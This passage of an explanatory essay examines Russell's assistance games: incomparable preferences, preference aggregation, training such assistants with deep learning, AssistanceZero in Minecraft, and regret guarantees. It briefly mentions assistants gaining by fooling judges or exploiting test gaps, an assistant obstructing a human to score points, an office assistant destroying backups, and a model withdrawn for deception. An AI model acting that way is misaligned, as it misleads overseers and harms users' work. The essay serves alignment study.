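People may be unable to rank some options. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better, nor think them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that forcing such a person to choose makes them look irrational, since they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. If they choose at random, a machine that assumes they have a definite preference will infer that they err half the time, and the rule above never favours deferring at that error rate. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't compare the options, and building machines that can represent this.

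In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the utility function that an assistance game tries to learn doesn't exist. The game allows the machine to be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but still assumes that they have one. Spizzirri argues that allowing incomplete rankings only postpones the difficulty, because when the machine has to act, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask someone, and asking every time is impractical. Spizzirri also rejects the appeal to preferences about preferences, since these can conflict in the same way.

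Russell says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can't necessarily articulate their values, so machines must respond to those values "whatever they are". This answers the worry that designers will write the values down wrongly. It doesn't fully answer Spizzirri, because representing values as a utility function already assumes something about what they are. But Spizzirri's argument depends on a disputed philosophical claim, and assistance games are supposed to encourage machines to ask people about hard choices. In practice, this is limited by how often people are willing to answer.

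### Whose preferences?

Russell's broadly utilitarian answer is that a machine serving many people should give everyone's preferences equal weight. *Human Compatible* draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed roughly that a rational agent that acts for a group and respects any preference all the members share must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

To add people's utilities, the machine needs a common scale. Doubling every number in Harriet's utility function doubles her influence on the total but changes none of her choices, so the machine can't tell from her behaviour which version is right.

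Some preferences also concern other people's well-being. Suppose Harriet's utility is h + ci, where h is her own well-being, i is Ivan's, and c is how much she cares about him. If c is negative, she benefits when he suffers. Russell follows Harsanyi in thinking that machines should give such malice no weight. Envy is harder to deal with. If Harriet also loses e points for every point by which Ivan's well-being exceeds hers, her utility becomes (1 + e)h + (c − e)i. Envy therefore reduces the weight on Ivan's well-being just as malice does, but concern about status is so common that ignoring it would mean ignoring much of what people want.

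Russell objects to the obvious alternative, a machine loyal only to its owner, because it would favour selfish people. Their machines could use plans that a considerate person's machine would rule out. If Harriet were running late to meet Ivan, for example, her machine might arrange for him to be even later. Laws against such behaviour would have loopholes. But nobody would buy an impartial machine, because it would leave to help people in greater need. Shah calls this the "Somalia problem".

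In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson rejects Russell's view that society can't allow loyal machines. Shah is also less worried than Russell. He suggests that if everyone had a capable machine, people might still punish antisocial behaviour much as they do now. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI makes it easier to break social norms or to catch those who do.

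### Exaggerating to get your way

Once a machine serves several people, each has a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-authored, studies a machine that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The paper applies the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem that, roughly, any deterministic rule for group decisions gives people reasons to be dishonest, unless one person dictates the result or only two results are possible.

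Fickinger and colleagues used two people and a robot on a small grid to show that the second person did best by acting naturally when the two wanted similar things, but did better by exaggerating when they wanted different things. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a quick way to compute a misleading demonstration, so we can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent deception. They compare this deception to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users in 2016. Pranksters fed Tay extreme messages, and in less than 24 hours it was making racist comments.

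Their remedy is for the machine to learn from choices that matter to the people making them. Someone who lies by choosing a worse option for themselves then receives that option. In a vote among three people over three options, a third of the possible sets of preferences give a voter a reason to lie if the vote only influences the machine. The share falls to a ninth if voters also receive what they vote for and care about this as much as about the machine's choice. If they care enough about what they receive, voting honestly is always their best choice.

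That is less reassuring for the powerful machines Russell has in mind. The more often the machine acts, the less people's own choices matter by comparison, and the more people can gain by misleading it.

Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not give the machine enough information. Suppose three people each have a different favourite, worth 0.52 to them and nothing to the others, and all three value a fourth option at 0.48. The fourth option is worth 1.44 in total, while each favourite is worth only 0.52. A machine that observes only people's first choices cannot identify this compromise. Fickinger and colleagues designed a method that reveals more of each person's ranking by never carrying out the same choice for them twice. It limits how far the machine can fall short of the best total, though the possible shortfall grows with the number of options.

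If the machine knows only how people rank the options, the result can depend entirely on how it combines the rankings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that Russell co-signed, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
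| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, C wins. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes transfer, A wins. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we set aside the narrowest of these victories, B wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's theorem by counting how strongly people feel, but that requires the common scale that behaviour can't supply.

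Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to use existing research on voting and collective decisions to settle who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it, but they don't say which method is best. They suggest, for example, borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies and appointing people to speak for small children and animals. Developers already combine conflicting judgments when they train language models on many people's ratings, often assuming that a single true reward function lies behind them all. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs that such methods can violate conditions that a good rule for combining preferences should meet.

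## Can assistance games be built with deep learning, and are they worth the trouble?

The objections so far rest on the assumption that someone could build a machine that keeps track of what people might want. The most capable AI systems are built with deep learning. Developers choose a score, usually called a loss function, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in a neural network until it scores well on its training examples. The developers don't write down how the system reasons, and even some researchers who admire assistance games doubt that this procedure would produce a machine that plays one.

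### Nobody writes the program that does the thinking

Rohin Shah, who went from CHAI to the AI company DeepMind, thinks assistance games are a very good framework. But he doesn't work on them, because he doubts they would help if general intelligence comes from larger and larger neural networks.

He describes training as a search through programs for one that scores well, and the intelligence ends up in the program it finds. For an assistance game to make a machine safer, the learned program itself would have to reason with uncertainty about what people want. But developers constrain only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason about human wishes at all.

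Suppose an office assistant learns in training to ask before it deletes files. It might ask because it is unsure whether the files matter, or because asking before a deletion has always scored well. Its behavior in training would be the same in either case. But if it could later destroy people's work in some other way, such as by overwriting the backups, it would have a reason to check first only if it were unsure what matters.

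Shah adds that trying to close this gap leads to many of the research problems that other alignment researchers already work on. He would be much keener on assistance games if AI seemed to be heading towards explicit planning or search, because programmers could then write in the uncertainty themselves.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* raised the same difficulty in 2022. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has no natural way to include an instruction such as "be uncertain about what people want". Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty extends to every other concept. For example, nobody knows how to tell a network to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, so that it would look at some snow and then make paperclips.

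Russell replied that this is true of deep learning, but that AI has other methods. Programmers wrote rule-based systems for decades. Russell counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as an old-fashioned program that searches a tree of possible moves, although it uses a neural network. Future systems might also combine learned and programmed parts, either because that works better or because developers want it for safety.

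Yudkowsky granted part of this. Developers can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple, precise goals in artificial environments, provided that the systems don't later meet situations more varied or demanding than those in training. He saw two gaps between that and what Russell needs:

- Nobody knows whether the system would still pursue its goal once it was generally intelligent and able, for example, to build other AI systems.
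- Programmers have to be able to define the goal exactly, in terms of the system's sensor readings or of an environment they fully understand. They can reward a system for making a webcam image look a certain way, but they don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the webcam.

The second gap looks worse for assistance games than for paperclips, since human preferences are much harder to define.

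Russell and Shah both think assistance games suit AI that plans explicitly, but they disagree about how likely such AI is. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell says that many basic concepts are still missing and that large language models "may be a detour on the route to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Peter Norvig, his co-author on a standard AI textbook, thinks researchers already have the basic template. Developers keep building more capable systems from language models, and Shah's objection applies to all of them.

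Russell's recent comments on those systems are pessimistic. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an article in The Information. The article's headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, paraphrases his view.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the original CIRL and off-switch papers, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said that using the technology of the time to design a system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk.

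His reason, which differs from Shah's, was that a system powerful enough to be a threat would have to track its uncertainty about people's objectives, and the available methods of probabilistic inference weren't good enough for that. He thought the theory could still help researchers find the right problems, above all how to estimate uncertainty about what people want. He also expected it to bring benefits sooner, for example by letting a company such as Facebook give its recommendation system richer goals than users' measurable behaviour.

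### What a single plan can do

If assistance games are this hard to build, they need to offer something that easier methods don't. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah wrote with Russell and others, makes the fullest case that they do. It compares assistance with reward learning, in which one part of a system works out what the human wants and a separate part then acts on the answer. In an assistance game, a single decision-maker does both, so it can plan to find something out later.

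On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained this with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make that now, ask her about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right pie is worth 10 points to Alice, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a late one loses 3 points. A system that must finish learning before it acts can guess now and average about 3.3 points (10/3), or wait for Alice, start late and get 7. The robot that makes the crust first gets the full 10.

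Shah described two more advantages. First, an assistant asks only questions that are likely to matter. A household robot built for reward learning might ask what colour you would paint your house, or where you would hide if Martians landed, because the answers are part of your reward function. It can't tell which questions matter without knowing what it is likely to do, and the other module handles that. Second, an assistant can learn in the middle of a task. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas a reward learner would have to watch her bake one pie before helping with the next.

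Shah says that alternating between the two modules doesn't solve this, because neither module accounts for the other when it plans. Reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication happens before any action.

The paper assumes that the machine plays the game optimally and examines only whether people would like the result. Shah points out that optimal play takes far too much computation for any realistic problem. He also distinguishes what a finished system does from how developers train it, since they might use ordinary human feedback to train a system that then behaves like an assistant. He can therefore consistently want AI to reason this way while doubting that anyone knows how to get such reasoning from deep learning.

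### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, which Russell co-wrote, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house, but both the human and the assistant can move around, place blocks and break them in a space 11 blocks by 10 by 10. The pair gains a point each time either player correctly places or breaks a block, and loses a point for each mistake. The houses come from a collection that earlier volunteers designed, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

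Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after much tuning, the best version built only 7 percent of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

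Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating moves, which it can do because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which actions will score. So the researchers gave the network four outputs:

- which action to take;
- how well the game is likely to go from here;
- what the human will probably do next;
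- how likely each type of block is at each place in the finished house.

The tree search uses all four. It tries an assistant action, draws a likely human action from the network's prediction, and averages the score over the houses that are still possible. If the network gives a 70 percent chance that a stone block belongs in some spot, placing one there has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance is 40 percent, the expected score is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

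With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, as one would expect if the assistant has to gather evidence about the goal over time.

The choice of simulated human also affected how well the assistants performed. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated humans, and used 18 recorded sessions with five people to make the ones that imitated real players. The two that only planned how to finish the house predicted real people badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The most useful simulated humans combined imitation with planning. This gives practical support to the view that a machine needs a realistic model of human error.

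The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that imitate how developers train commercial ones. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The "fine-tuned" one then learned to copy an expert human helper. All the assistants worked with the best of the simulated humans.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
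|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human helper. The order of the last four varied, and nobody told participants which helper was which. On average, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones itself.

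### What the Minecraft experiment leaves open

AssistanceZero answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy problems, but it provides much less evidence about safety. The game has no off switch, and the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant would let someone stop it. The experiment also doesn't test how the assistant behaves when its prior is wrong, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and the assistant was never asked to help build anything else, such as a bridge. Each game also had one person with one fixed goal, and players could undo almost any mistake by breaking a block.

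The comparison with commercial methods is also incomplete because it omits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of language models usually add this step, which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because raters would have had to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

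The experiment supports Russell's point that developers can combine a network with explicit search and make it represent uncertainty about the goal. But Yudkowsky's second gap remains. Programmers can define a house made of blocks exactly, and in training they could check the network's guesses against the real plan, whereas nobody has an equivalent record of human preferences to check guesses against.

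Shah's worry also remains, because the network did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let it choose actions directly. A developer who wanted to save computing power would therefore drop the search, leaving a learned program whose reasoning nobody wrote. The program would still output probabilities for each block, but its choice of action might not depend on them.

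Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model this way. The moves would be chat messages. One model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions. It would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would be given the real task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, and the assistant would have an incentive to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

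That would remove one incentive to deceive, but the assistant could still benefit from fooling the judge or exploiting gaps in the tests. Shah's objection also applies in full, since a model could do well in such training without being uncertain about anything.

### Guarantees for a simpler game

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-wrote, is more theoretical. Its goal is to find algorithms that provably learn to play well in a reasonable amount of time.

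Their game has T rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and then responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They start with no common language, so the human's actions must both earn reward and come to mean something to the assistant.

The researchers measure success by "assistance regret". Take the best fixed pair of strategies, one for each player, that anyone could have picked with full knowledge of all T preferences. Then

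assistance regret = α × (total reward of that best pair) − (total reward actually earned),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demanding the comparison is. The main results use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best pair would have earned 800 points over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 506, and a human and assistant who earned 480 have a regret of about 26.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that their algorithms keep regret over T rounds to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of available actions. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and the pair eventually earns at least about 63 percent of the best possible total. Halving this bound on regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a change of strategy through a sequence of actions, the bound on total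 regret falls to roughly √T, and halving the per-round bound takes only about four times as many rounds.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best result unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems thought to be intractable. This makes Shah's remark about computation precise. The limit applies even in this simple game, where both players want exactly the same thing.

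The assumptions are strong:

- The human follows a prescribed algorithm too. It works out a joint strategy for both players and changes it only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. Real people don't do this.
- The assistant sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the original CIRL game.
- The possible preferences and actions are finite in number, and the computing time can grow with both. That is manageable for a few thousand preferences but not for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.
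- Preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The paper proves that learning runs into fundamental limits if they can, so the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that makes people easier to please.

### Helping without working out the goal

Some researchers want to avoid the inference problem altogether. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", roughly how much the user's next actions influence what happens later. The assistant doesn't need to know what the user is trying to write, and it doesn't interrupt with questions.

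The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the user has a real choice to make. The researchers take programs that people have written, pick a random starting point in each, and use a language model to estimate how likely the text that follows is. They train the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. If each word or symbol had a probability of 0.9 and the threshold were 0.5, the assistant would learn to write six of them and stop, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

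In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, although it made 38 percent fewer of them, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The method needs only existing text and no human ratings, so it is much easier to apply to language models than AssistanceZero.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, with the user's influence as a proxy for the user's reward. Empowerment is therefore a fixed objective, which Russell set out to avoid. This does little harm in code completion, since users can ignore a bad suggestion. A more powerful machine could give people influence they don't want, or give one person influence at another's expense, and this objective would give it no reason to ask first.
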